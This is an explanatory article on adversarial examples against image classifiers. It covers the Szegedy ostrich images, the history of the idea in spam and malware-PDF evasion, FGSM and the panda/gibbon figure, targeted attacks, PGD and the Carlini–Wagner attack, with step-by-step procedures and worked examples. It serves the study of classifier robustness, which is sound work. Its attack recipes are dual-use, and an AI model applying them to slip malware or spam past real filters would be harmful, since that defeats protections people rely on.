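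A low bound would guarantee that small changes can't alter the label, but a high bound leaves open whether they can. With AlexNet's bound, the gap between two logits can change by at most √2 × 790,000 times the L2 norm of the perturbation. If a picture's correct label leads every rival by 10 logits, no perturbation with a norm below about 0.000009 can flip the label. Changing a single colour value by one 8-bit step has a norm of 0.0039, more than 400 times as much, so the bound doesn't rule out any change that an 8-bit image file could store. The ostrich perturbations had norms of about 2.5, nearly 300,000 times the guaranteed distance.

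Szegedy and colleagues note that large bounds don't imply adversarial examples, and suggest adding the bounds to the training loss to keep them low. They also admit that their analysis can't explain why different networks make the same mistakes. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"*, slides for a Carnegie Mellon University reading group, Shalizi (2014) found the analysis "not very persuasive" as an explanation. He objected that a Lipschitz constant describes the worst case anywhere in the input space, whereas adversarial examples depend on how the network behaves near particular pictures.

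### Rare, but near every picture

The results seem contradictory. A network that labels more than 98% of new digits correctly must have learned something that holds beyond its training set, yet for every digit there is an almost identical image that it mislabels.

Szegedy and colleagues guess that adversarial examples lie in "pockets", small regions of the input space that random sampling almost never hits but that an optimiser can find. In their conclusion, they compare these examples to the rational numbers. Every interval on the number line, however short, contains fractions, but a number drawn at random from it has zero probability of being a fraction. In the same way, adversarial examples could lie close to virtually every test picture and still be too rare to turn up in a test set.

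This removes the contradiction because test accuracy is an average over naturally occurring pictures, so mistakes that almost never occur naturally don't lower it. Someone in Shalizi's reading group made the same point, that a model could be wrong on a dense set of inputs without any effect on its measured error.

The comparison between adversarial examples and rational numbers fails if taken literally. The logits of these networks change continuously with the pixel values, so if the correct label has a clear lead on some picture, it keeps that lead throughout a small region around the picture. The same is true of a wrong label, so an adversarial example whose wrong label has a clear lead is surrounded by a small region of other adversarial examples. Rational numbers have no such regions, because every interval also contains irrational numbers. A weaker version of the guess can still be true,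 in which adversarial examples form pockets that have some volume and lie near most pictures without touching them.

The experiments give good evidence for one half of this weaker version, that adversarial examples are nearby, because the search succeeded on every picture Szegedy and colleagues tried. There is less evidence for the other half, that adversarial examples are rare. Random noise did not do comparable damage, but Szegedy and colleagues concede that they don't know how often adversarial examples appear. The attack also works on linear classifiers, which is hard to explain with pockets because a linear classifier with two classes divides the input space with a single flat boundary, leaving no room for small enclosed regions.

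### Who was first?

People had been fooling classifiers on purpose for years before 2013. Early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", and once e-mail programs filtered these out, spammers started distorting their text. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a paper that proposed the problem to data-mining researchers, describes filters that remove stray punctuation and bogus formatting tags before classifying a message, and count them as further evidence of spam.

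In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the research to 2004. That year Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam message could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. A spammer might misspell telltale words or add words common in legitimate mail. Biggio and Roli call these the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters. They think it is a mistake to date the field to 2014, and complain that work on deep networks has rediscovered what security researchers already knew.

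The closest forerunner, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), dates from earlier in 2013, although its online copy is from 2017. It used gradients to attack classifiers that sort inputs into malicious and legitimate. Such a classifier computes a score g(x) and calls the input malicious if the score is high enough. The attacker starts from a malicious input and follows the gradient to lower the score, keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the smallest change that would cause a mistake. Biggio and colleagues used a fixed limit because an input that only just crosses the boundary is easy to stop by moving the threshold a little, so an attacker does better to aim for a confident mistake.

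In 2013, Biggio and colleagues demonstrated the attack on an MNIST digit, making a classifier mistake a "3" for a "7". The changes were limited to a total of 5,000 grey levels across the image, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white. The altered digit looked only faintly like a 7. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest gap it can find. In November 2014, Shalizi wrote that someone should try adversarial examples on a support vector machine, apparently unaware that Biggio and colleagues already had.

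Their main test used 500 PDF files that carried malware and 500 harmless ones. The classifier's only input was how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can't safely remove them, so they allowed the attack only to raise the counts. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was nearly always enough to get a malicious file past a linear support vector machine.

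Small neural networks seemed far more robust mostly because the attack got stuck. The gradient of such a network's score contains the factor g(1 − g), which is about 0.001 when the network is 99.9% sure that a file is malicious, so the search had almost no slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues helped the search progress by adding a second term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones. The cross-entropy loss that Szegedy and colleagues minimised mostly avoids this problem. For the label "legitimate", the loss is −log(1 − g). The logarithm cancels the factor (1 − g) in the gradient and leaves g, which is close to 1 when the network is almost certain that the file is malicious.

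Goodfellow calls Biggio's and Szegedy's discoveries concurrent. He notes that Biggio's paper came out first, and that his own earliest written record of Szegedy's work is a 2012 e-mail. The 2011 date for Szegedy's discovery comes from Szegedy's memory. The ostrich pictures must be later than that, because they were made using AlexNet, which dates from 2012.

Earlier researchers had already evaded trained classifiers, including neural networks, and some had used gradients to do it. Szegedy and colleagues gave adversarial examples their name and showed that the best image classifiers of the time would return a label of the attacker's choice for a picture that looked unchanged. A spam filter can miss a message because the sender knows which words it looks for and misspells them. It was harder to explain why AlexNet labelled altered pictures as ostriches, because people could see no difference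 between them and the originals.

ICLR (2024) named "Intriguing properties of neural networks" runner-up for its first Test of Time award, ten years after publishing it. The winner was Kingma and Welling's "Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes". The programme chairs wrote that the runner-up's idea had "helped spawn" research on attacking and defending neural networks.

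## How did the panda become a gibbon?

Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to make new adversarial examples throughout training, but the L-BFGS search was too slow for that. In their 2015 ICLR paper, they used the panda to demonstrate a faster method that needs only one gradient.

### The three panels

The panda figure shows the clean photograph on the left and a pattern that looks like coloured static in the middle. The image on the right is the photograph plus 0.007 times the pattern. Each panel includes GoogLeNet's label and confidence.

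| Panel | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph, x | panda | 57.7% |
| Pattern of signs, shown alone | nematode | 8.2% |
| x + 0.007 × pattern | gibbon | 99.3% |

Some sources give these numbers differently. Lecture slides from USC round them to 58%, 8% and 99%, and Goodfellow's KDnuggets article *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* gives 60% for the panda. A 2017 blog post, *When DNNs go wrong*, gives 59.7%, probably a misprint.

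Each entry in the pattern is +1 or −1, or 0 where the gradient is exactly zero. GoogLeNet received the photograph plus 0.007 times this pattern, so the middle panel shows the perturbation magnified about 143 times.

GoogLeNet's top label for the pattern alone was "nematode", a kind of roundworm, with only 8.2% confidence. "Gibbon" can therefore have had no more than 8.2%. People don't see a gibbon in the pattern either. According to Elsayed and colleagues, human observers can't recognise any meaningful structure in it, even when it is magnified.

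Taking signs makes the pattern harder to interpret, because a pixel value that barely affects the loss changes by as much as the one that affects it most. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this even in a classifier with a single layer of weights, which they trained to tell 3s from 7s. The most damaging pattern for that classifier is the signs of its weights, but a person looking at the pattern can't readily tell that it is related to 3s and 7s.

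### The fast gradient sign method

The attacker wants to raise the loss as much as possible without changing any value by more than ε. Write g for the input gradient at the clean image, so that $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss rises with the i-th value. For a small perturbation,

$$J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i$$

This approximation, called linearising the loss, treats the gradient as constant from x to x + δ. The loss on the clean image is fixed, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible.

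Each term of the sum contains just one pixel value, so the attacker can deal with the values one at a time. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is to raise the value by the full ε. If $g_i$ is negative, the best choice is to lower it by ε, and the product is again positive. Either way, the term comes to ε times the size of $g_i$. Putting all the values together gives

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{predicted rise in the loss} = \varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|g_i| = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

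The last expression uses the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. Goodfellow and colleagues named the formula for δ the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM.

Julia Evans's Code Words article *Neural networks are magical* works through a gradient with five entries: −0.01, −0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. With ε = 1, the best change is (−1, −1, 1, 1, 1), and the predicted rise is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.08. With the panda's ε of 0.007, the rise would be 0.00056. The real calculation is the same, but the gradient has 150,528 entries.

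The best change uses only the signs of the gradient because its size is limited in the L∞ norm. Under an L2 limit, the best change is proportional to the gradient itself, so the values with the largest gradient entries change the most. Such a change with the same Euclidean length as Evans's five signs would have a slightly higher predicted rise, 0.089, but would alter the last value by 1.68, well over the L∞ limit of 1.

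For GoogLeNet, the attacker would go through these steps:

1. Run the network forwards on the clean photograph to get its probabilities.
2. Compute the loss for the correct label, "panda".
3. Apply the chain rule backwards through all the layers, continuing past the first layer to the pixels, to get g.
4. Replace every entry of g with its sign.
5. Multiply the signs by 0.007 and add them to the photograph.

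A second forward run then shows whether the label has changed. The printed formula doesn't include the condition that x + δ must be a valid image, so a program also has to clip any pixel value outside the permitted range to the nearest limit.

The second run is necessary because the formula is only an estimate for a network with many layers. It is exact for logistic regression, which Goodfellow and colleagues used to classify the 3s and 7s. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the loss rises steadily as the score moves in the wrong direction, so no other change within the budget can raise the loss more. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised that classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the estimate to work on deep networks too, because they thought these networks behave almost linearly.

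### Where the gradient points

For the cross-entropy loss, calculus gives the input gradient in terms of the logits:

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,\big(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

Each wrong class k contributes to the gradient the direction that raises k's logit fastest relative to the correct class's logit, weighted by the probability the network already gives k. The gradient therefore points mainly towards the wrong classes to which the network gives the highest probabilities.

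The gradient also shrinks as the network becomes more confident, because the weights add up to one minus the probability of the correct label. Their sum was 0.423 for the panda. At 99.99% confidence, it would have been 0.0001, and a step proportional to the gradient would have been thousands of times shorter. FGSM avoids this problem by discarding the gradient's size, so even a tiny gradient produces a full step of ε.

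In *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) list two ways the method can fail. The gradient can be exactly zero, in which case it has no sign and the method does not change the image. Or there may be no step in the chosen direction that changes the label, even one that takes the pixel values to their limits.

### Did anyone choose "gibbon"?

The formula printed in the panda's caption and text can't be used to aim for a chosen class such as "gibbon", because the only label in it is y, the correct one. Patterson's slides for a short talk, *Adversarial Examples*, correctly describe the method as moving away from the correct label rather than towards a particular error. Andrej Karpathy's *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* instead introduces the panda as an image that an attacker can turn into "any other class of choice", with "gibbon" as the example. Other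 attacks can do that, as the ostrich images had already shown.

"Gibbon" was therefore the label that happened to score highest once "panda" no longer did. It may already have been a strong rival before the attack, since the gradient gives more weight to such labels, but the figure doesn't show how the remaining 42.3% was split among the other classes.

When an attack doesn't aim for a particular label, the wrong label is often close to the right one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio note in their physical-world paper that such attacks can produce uninteresting errors on ImageNet, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Rozsa and colleagues altered a photograph of a tiger shark along the gradient itself, rather than the sign of the gradient, and the new label was "white shark" or "hammerhead", depending on the network. Pandas and gibbons are not very similar, but both are furry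 mammals.

Using the correct label in the formula has a side effect that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) call label leaking in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. After they trained Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, it correctly labelled 76.6% of clean test images but 87.6% of images attacked with FGSM at a budget of four 8-bit steps. They attribute this to the single step based on the correct label, which is so predictable that the network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. They advise researchers to use the network's own predicted label in the formula instead. This would make no difference for the panda, because GoogLeNet's prediction was correct.

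### What do the two confidences imply?

GoogLeNet classified the clean photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, leaving 42.3% for other labels. Its confidence before the attack was therefore lower than people tend to remember.

The confidences set a lower limit on how far the logits moved. Before the attack, "gibbon" had a probability of at most 0.423, which it would have had only if every other wrong class had none. After the attack, "panda" had at most 0.007. Since the gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities,

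$$z_{\text{gibbon}} - z_{\text{panda}} \le \ln\frac{0.423}{0.577} = -0.31 \quad \text{before}$$

$$z_{\text{gibbon}} - z_{\text{panda}} \ge \ln\frac{0.993}{0.007} = 4.95 \quad \text{after}$$

The gap between the network's scores for "gibbon" and "panda" moved by at least 5.3 in favour of "gibbon", which multiplied the odds of "gibbon" against "panda" by more than 190. A movement of 5.3 averages about 0.000035 for each of the 150,528 input values.

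The gap probably changed by more than that. It would have had to change by at least 9.0 if "gibbon" had started with a probability of 1%, and by at least 12.2 if the 999 wrong classes had shared the remaining 42.3% equally.

The loss rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96. FGSM's estimate of this rise would probably have been too low, because the loss gets steeper as the correct label loses probability, but the step can be in a good direction even when the estimate is poor. If only the two labels mattered, and the gap between their scores moved by exactly 5.3 in proportion to the size of the step, the slope at the clean photograph would predict a rise of 2.2, about half of the real one.

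FGSM is designed to lower the probability of the correct label, not to produce high confidence in a wrong one. The lost probability could in principle spread over many other labels, but in the panda's case, almost all of it went to "gibbon".

### Is the change too small to save?

According to the figure's caption, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixels to real numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues don't state the scale of those numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.007 is 1.8 steps of an 8-bit file. On a scale from −1 to 1, where one step is 0.0078, it is 0.9 steps, which fits the caption much better. Patterson also treats ε as just under one step of a signed 8-bit number, 1/2⁷. The slides print these values as 0.07 and 0.08, with the decimal point misplaced.

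Elsayed and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, write that the perturbation is smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range and that a standard 8-bit PNG file can't store it. This also fits the −1 to 1 scale, because 0.007 divided by a range of 2 is 0.0035, just below 1/255 (about 0.0039). The scale is still an inference, but if it is right, the panda's perturbation was about half as large per value as the average distortion of the ostrich images.

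In his KDnuggets article, Goodfellow goes further. He says that the change was made to the 32-bit numbers that the network receives, and was so small that the 8-bit version printed in the paper stayed the same. Whether a change of 0.9 steps disappears on saving depends on how the program converts the numbers. *DMS* (2024), a paper on keeping attacks intact when saving them, lists three usual ways: rounding to the nearest whole number, truncating (dropping everything after the decimal point) and rounding up. Here is what each would do to a pixel value of 100 that the attack raises or lowers by 0.9 steps, along with a fourth rule that drops any change smaller than one step:

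| Conversion | Raised to 100.9 | Lowered to 99.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Round to nearest | 101 | 99 |
| Truncate | 100 | 99 |
| Round up | 101 | 100 |
| Drop changes below one step | 100 | 100 |

Rounding to the nearest whole number would preserve the attack and slightly enlarge it, to one full step in every value. Truncating would remove the upward changes but turn the downward ones into full steps. Only the fourth rule leaves the picture unchanged, as Goodfellow describes. It matches the paper's argument that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes too small for the camera or the file to record. But an image program that rounds or truncates the altered picture doesn't follow this rule.

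Resizing makes this harder to work out. Shrinking the photograph to fit GoogLeNet's input could have left its pixel values between whole steps before the attack began, and a shift of 0.9 steps would still change the rounded value about nine times out of ten. Settling the question would require the original pixel values, GoogLeNet's conversion code and the program that saved the figure. Neither the paper nor Goodfellow's article gives them.

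If Goodfellow's account is right, the two pandas in the published figure are the same 8-bit image, so there is no difference for readers to see, and GoogLeNet would give both the same label. The 99.3% confidence in "gibbon" was for the 32-bit version, which the figure can't show.

Later researchers paid more attention to saving. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner also searched among real numbers and then rounded. They found that rounding slightly weakens an attack, and they write that this matters when the perturbation is very small, so they counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding. If rounding had weakened it too much, they adjusted one pixel value at a time until they had restored it. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) is about the gap between real-valued and whole-number images. *DMS* uses the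 gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down, which for the panda would give the same result as rounding to the nearest whole number.

A perturbation can be large enough to save in an image file and still be invisible. Rozsa and colleagues restricted their attacks to whole pixel values. The network VGG-16 classified their tiger shark as a white shark after each value changed by at most one step. A public copy of GoogLeNet needed a change of three steps to classify it as a hammerhead, and people couldn't see that change either.

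### How typical is the panda?

Goodfellow and colleagues show one ImageNet photograph and don't say how they picked it. Szegedy and colleagues, by contrast, had drawn theirs at random. The success rates in the panda paper come from smaller pictures and larger budgets:

| Classifier | Pictures | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with one layer of weights | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
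| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These rates don't apply to changes as small as the panda's. On MNIST, the attack could change each pixel by 64 steps of an 8-bit file, which is easy to see and about 70 times the panda's change. Goodfellow and colleagues justify this size by arguing that each pixel of a digit means roughly "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier ought to tolerate changes smaller than half the range, as people do. The CIFAR-10 figure is harder to convert into steps because they preprocessed those pictures. The preprocessed values had a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the attack moved each one by about a fifth of that.

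Kurakin and colleagues later measured FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. One Inception v3 network, with no training against attacks, had these results, with ε in 8-bit steps:

| | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |

At ε = 2, more than twice the panda's budget, the network mislabelled at least 47% of the photographs that it had previously labelled correctly, so up to 53% withstood the attack. Elsewhere in the paper, Kurakin and colleagues report an error rate of 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32, somewhat higher than in this table. By either figure, a single small step fools a classifier of this kind very often, but far from always.

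Raising the budget from 2 to 16 reduced the network's accuracy by only another four percentage points. This is probably because FGSM measures the slope once, at the clean image, and follows it as far as the budget allows, although the slope may be quite different further out. Kurakin and colleagues also tried taking steps of one 8-bit level, recomputing the gradient each time and keeping the total change within the budget. With 20 such steps and a budget of 16, the error rate on 1,000 images rose to 78%, compared with 65% for the single step on the same network. In their physical-world paper, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio did reduce accuracy almost to zero with a single step, but they needed a budget of 128, at which people could no longer recognise the pictures.

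### Trying it on another panda

Julia Evans's article describes her attempt to reproduce the result in 2015 with a downloaded GoogLeNet that researchers at Berkeley had trained. The network labeled a photograph of a panda correctly with 99.57% confidence. She then took a single step along the signs of the gradient, and the label changed to "weasel". The step changed each value in the image by 1, apparently on a scale from 0 to 255, which is about the size of the change in the original panda figure.

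The result suggests that the attack did not depend on the classifier's modest confidence in the original panda image. For her photograph, "panda" led every other label by at least 5.4 logits, and one small step still changed the label.

Evans expected that adding the step would make the picture less like a panda, and was puzzled when it made it more like one. She had to subtract the step instead, because her printed code computes the gradient of the probability of "panda", whereas FGSM uses the gradient of the loss. The loss falls whenever that probability rises, so the two gradients have opposite signs everywhere, and subtracting one step is the same as adding the other.

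Evans had less success when she tried to make the network classify a dog as a tennis ball. The network's answers changed, but only to other kinds of dog. Jeff Dean of Google suggested to her that the network was better at recognizing dogs because its training set contained many more of them than pandas.

Her panda isn't an exact replication, since both the photograph and the network's weights were different from those Goodfellow and colleagues used. GoogLeNet is a design, and separately trained copies have different weights. Rozsa and colleagues tested two public copies, one from Berkeley and one from Princeton, which got 31.1% and 32.9% of ImageNet's validation photographs wrong.

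## How is the wrong answer chosen in advance?

FGSM moves a picture away from its correct label, and whichever other label then scores highest wins. An attacker who wants a particular label t has to move the picture towards t instead. To do this, they replace the loss for the correct label y with the loss for t, and lower it instead of raising it:

$$\text{untargeted:}\ \ \delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big) \qquad \text{targeted:}\ \ \delta = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,t)\big)$$

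The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes the untargeted attack as "undoing training". The targeted attack resembles training the network to give the picture x the wrong label t, except that the attacker changes the pixels instead of the weights.

### A worked example with three classes

Take a picture of four values, all 0.5, and a classifier with a single layer of weights:

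| Class | Weights | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| panda | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1.5 |
| gibbon | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1.0 |
| ostrich | (−1, 1, 0, 1) | 0.5 |

These are the logits of the earlier softmax example, with probabilities of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186.

For the untargeted attack, each wrong class contributes its weights minus the panda's, multiplied by its probability:

$$\nabla_x J(x, \text{panda}) = 0.307\,(0,-2,0,1) + 0.186\,(-2,0,-1,1) = (-0.37,\,-0.61,\,-0.19,\,0.49)$$

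The signs are (−, −, −, +), so the attack lowers the first three values and raises the fourth.

For an attack that aims at "ostrich", the same rule gives

$$\nabla_x J(x, \text{ostrich}) = 0.506\,(2,0,1,-1) + 0.307\,(2,-2,1,0) = (1.63,\,-0.61,\,0.81,\,-0.51)$$

The attacker wants this loss to fall and therefore steps against the gradient, with signs (−, +, −, +).

| Step | ε | New picture | panda | gibbon | ostrich | Label |
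|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | panda |
| Away from "panda" | 0.2 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.7) | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | gibbon |
| Towards "ostrich" | 0.2 | (0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7) | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | panda |
| Towards "ostrich" | 0.3 | (0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | ostrich |

The untargeted step produced "gibbon" because panda's logit fell below gibbon's, which stayed at 1.0. With the same budget, the step towards "ostrich" raised that label's probability from 19% to 35%, but "panda" remained the most probable label.

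The logits determine how large a perturbation ε each attack needs. In the untargeted attack, panda's logit is 1.5 − 3ε and gibbon's is always 1.0, so they are equal at ε = 1/6. In the targeted attack, panda's logit is 1.5 − ε and ostrich's is 0.5 + 3ε, so they are equal at ε = 1/4. Choosing "ostrich" in advance therefore requires a perturbation one and a half times as large as accepting any error does.

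Other combinations of signs can't reduce these costs. For a classifier with one layer of weights, the smallest L∞ change that brings class k level with "panda" is

$$\varepsilon_k = \frac{z_{\text{panda}} - z_k}{\|w_k - w_{\text{panda}}\|_1}$$

The numerator is the gap the attacker must close, and the denominator is how much that gap can shrink per unit of pixel change. The perturbation needed is 0.5/3 for "gibbon" and 1.0/4 for "ostrich". If the attacker must keep the L2 norm small instead, the denominator is the L2 norm of the weight difference. The perturbations needed then have L2 norms of 0.22 for "gibbon" and 0.41 for "ostrich", a ratio of 1.8.

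Reaching a lower-ranked class can take a smaller perturbation than reaching the one in second place. Suppose a fourth class has a logit of 0, which is 1.5 below "panda", but its weights differ from the panda's by a total of 10. Its logit would equal the panda's at ε = 0.15, a smaller ε than for "gibbon".

In real networks, the choice of target matters even to an attacker who would accept any error. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner treat an untargeted attack as a quicker but often less accurate substitute for trying every target and keeping the result closest to the original image. Trying all 999 wrong labels on ImageNet takes too long, so AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for testing defences, tries only the nine with the highest logits. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) gives two photographs on which AutoAttack failed but an attack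 aimed at a lower-ranked label succeeded. That label had the 18th-highest logit for one photograph and the 52nd-highest for the other.

### Why does one step often miss?

In the worked example, one large step works as well as many small ones because the signs of the gradient for "ostrich" are always positive, negative, positive and negative, whatever the probabilities are. In a deep network, the gradient may change as the input changes. Kurakin and colleagues note that iterative methods, unlike many one-step methods, typically don't rely on a linear approximation of the network.

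An untargeted attack can tolerate a poor approximation, since on ImageNet any of 999 labels counts as a success. A targeted attack has to reach one of them. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner tested the single targeted step, trying different values of ε for each picture and counting a success if any of them produced the chosen label:

| Pictures | Classes | Easiest wrong label | Random wrong label | Hardest wrong label |
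|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 100% | 2% | 0% |

For ImageNet, the "easiest" column counts any error, and the "hardest" label is the one that the network, Inception v3, considered least likely.

A single step towards the least likely label still makes the classifier much less accurate. When Kurakin and colleagues took one such step on each ImageNet validation photograph, the accuracy of their Inception v3 model fell from 78.4% to about 30%, for limits of 2 to 16 levels on the change to each 8-bit pixel value. Together with Carlini and Wagner's 0% success rate at reaching the target, this suggests that the step usually moves the picture out of the correct class and into a wrong class other than the target.

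### Many small steps

The remedy is the series of small steps, each with a fresh gradient, that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced in their physical-world paper. In its targeted form, the method is

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_N - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x_N,t)\big)\Big\}$$

where α is the size of one step. The attacker goes through this loop:

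1. Compute the gradient of the loss for t at the current picture.
2. Move every value by α against the sign of its gradient entry.
3. Return any value that is now more than ε from its clean value to the edge of the budget.
4. Return any value outside the valid range to the nearest limit.
5. Go back to the start, or stop.

The third line clips each pixel value to within ε of its value in the clean picture, so the changes can't add up to more than ε. With ε = 4 on the scale from 0 to 255, a value that began at 100 stays between 96 and 104.

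Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio used α = 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 5 steps for a budget of 4 and 10 for a budget of 8. This lets a value reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead stopped as soon as the label changed, because they wanted the smallest change that works. An attacker who wants high confidence in the wrong label continues past that point.

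Attacks of this kind are called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Projecting a picture means replacing it with the nearest one that the rules allow. Under an L∞ limit, projection is the clipping described above. Under an L2 limit, it shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε. Some versions of PGD step along the sign of the gradient, and others step along the gradient itself.

### A cat labelled "guacamole"

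In *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye used PGD to make Inception v3 label a photograph of a cat "guacamole", a target he picked arbitrarily. He let each pixel value change by up to 2/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. At each of 100 steps, he changed the picture by 0.1 times the gradient itself, then clipped the result to stay within that limit.

His program printed the loss for "guacamole" every ten steps. The last column converts each figure back into a probability:

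| Step | Loss for "guacamole" | Probability of "guacamole" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.19 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 30 | 0.032 | 96.8% |
| 100 | 0.0089 | 99.1% |

By step 20, "guacamole" had more than half of the probability, so it was already the label. The remaining 80 steps only raised the classifier's confidence in it.

| | Panda | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Network | GoogLeNet | Inception v3 |
| Choice of the wrong label | None | Athalye chose it |
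| Gradients computed | 1 | 100 |
| Largest change, as a share of the pixel range | 0.35%, if the scale was −1 to 1 | 0.78% |
| Confidence in the wrong label | 99.3% | 99.1% |

People often say the panda shows that an attacker can make a network give whatever answer they like, but the cat is a better example. Athalye allowed a change about twice as large as the panda's, but he writes that the altered photograph looked the same as the original. Like the panda, the cat is a single photograph, so it gives no success rate.

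### Aiming for the least likely label

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio chose targets far from the correct label by picking, for each picture, the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. In a well-trained network, that label usually has little in common with the correct one. In their example, the network classifies a dog as an airplane.

Kurakin and colleagues compared this attack with the untargeted version of the same loop. The table gives the share of ImageNet validation photographs that an ordinary Inception v3 still labelled correctly, with ε in 8-bit steps:

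| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the correct label | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Towards the least likely label | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The targeted attack had the harder task but caused more errors than the untargeted loop, an example of the hardness inversion that Gilmer and colleagues describe. At ε = 16, the untargeted loop must have failed to find adversarial examples that existed for about a quarter of the photographs.

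The table counts every error, so it doesn't show how often the classifier gave the least likely label. Carlini and Wagner measured this on Inception v3. The iterated attack produced the least likely label for 98% of photographs when they let it use whatever budget it needed.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had tackled with L-BFGS, finding the smallest change that produces t. They compared seven penalties for failing to reach t, including the cross-entropy loss, and chose one that uses the logits directly:

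$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The difference inside the brackets is the strongest rival's lead over t. It is positive while the attack is failing, zero when t draws level and negative when t wins. The number κ sets the target lead for t. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 in their main tests, so pushing t further ahead once it had drawn level did not reduce the penalty. With κ = 5, the target would be odds of 148 to 1 in favour of t. The constant c multiplies the penalty, and the attacker looks for the smallest c that works.

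In the worked example, the lead of "panda" over "ostrich" is 1.0 on the clean picture, 0.2 after the step of 0.2 and −0.2 after the step of 0.3. The gradient of this lead is panda's weights minus ostrich's, or (2, 0, 1, −1). Its second entry is zero because increasing the second value raises both labels' scores equally. The cross-entropy step increased that value anyway to make "gibbon" less likely, although "ostrich" only had to overtake "panda". An attack that directly reduces the lead can leave the second value unchanged. "Ostrich" still ties with "panda" at ε = 1/4, but the L2 norm of the change falls from 0.50 to 0.43.

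On MNIST, the searches that used cross-entropy always succeeded, but their perturbations were 25% to 29% longer than those found with the logit penalty. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the constant c, which has to balance the size of the change against the penalty throughout the search. They found that the logit of t rises at an almost constant rate along the straight line from a clean picture to an adversarial one. The slope of a penalty computed from the softmax probabilities varies far more, so no single c works along the whole line.

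They also avoided clipping by writing each pixel value as ½(tanh w + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and searching over w.

The L∞ version needed another modification because the L∞ norm depends only on the largest entry of δ. Gradient descent reduces that entry while another grows, and the search alternates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every entry above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% each time all the entries were below it.

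### What does a chosen label cost?

Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 had labelled correctly. The table gives the average size of the successful perturbations, on the scale from 0 to 1:

| Attack | Norm | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated signed steps | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Carlini–Wagner | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
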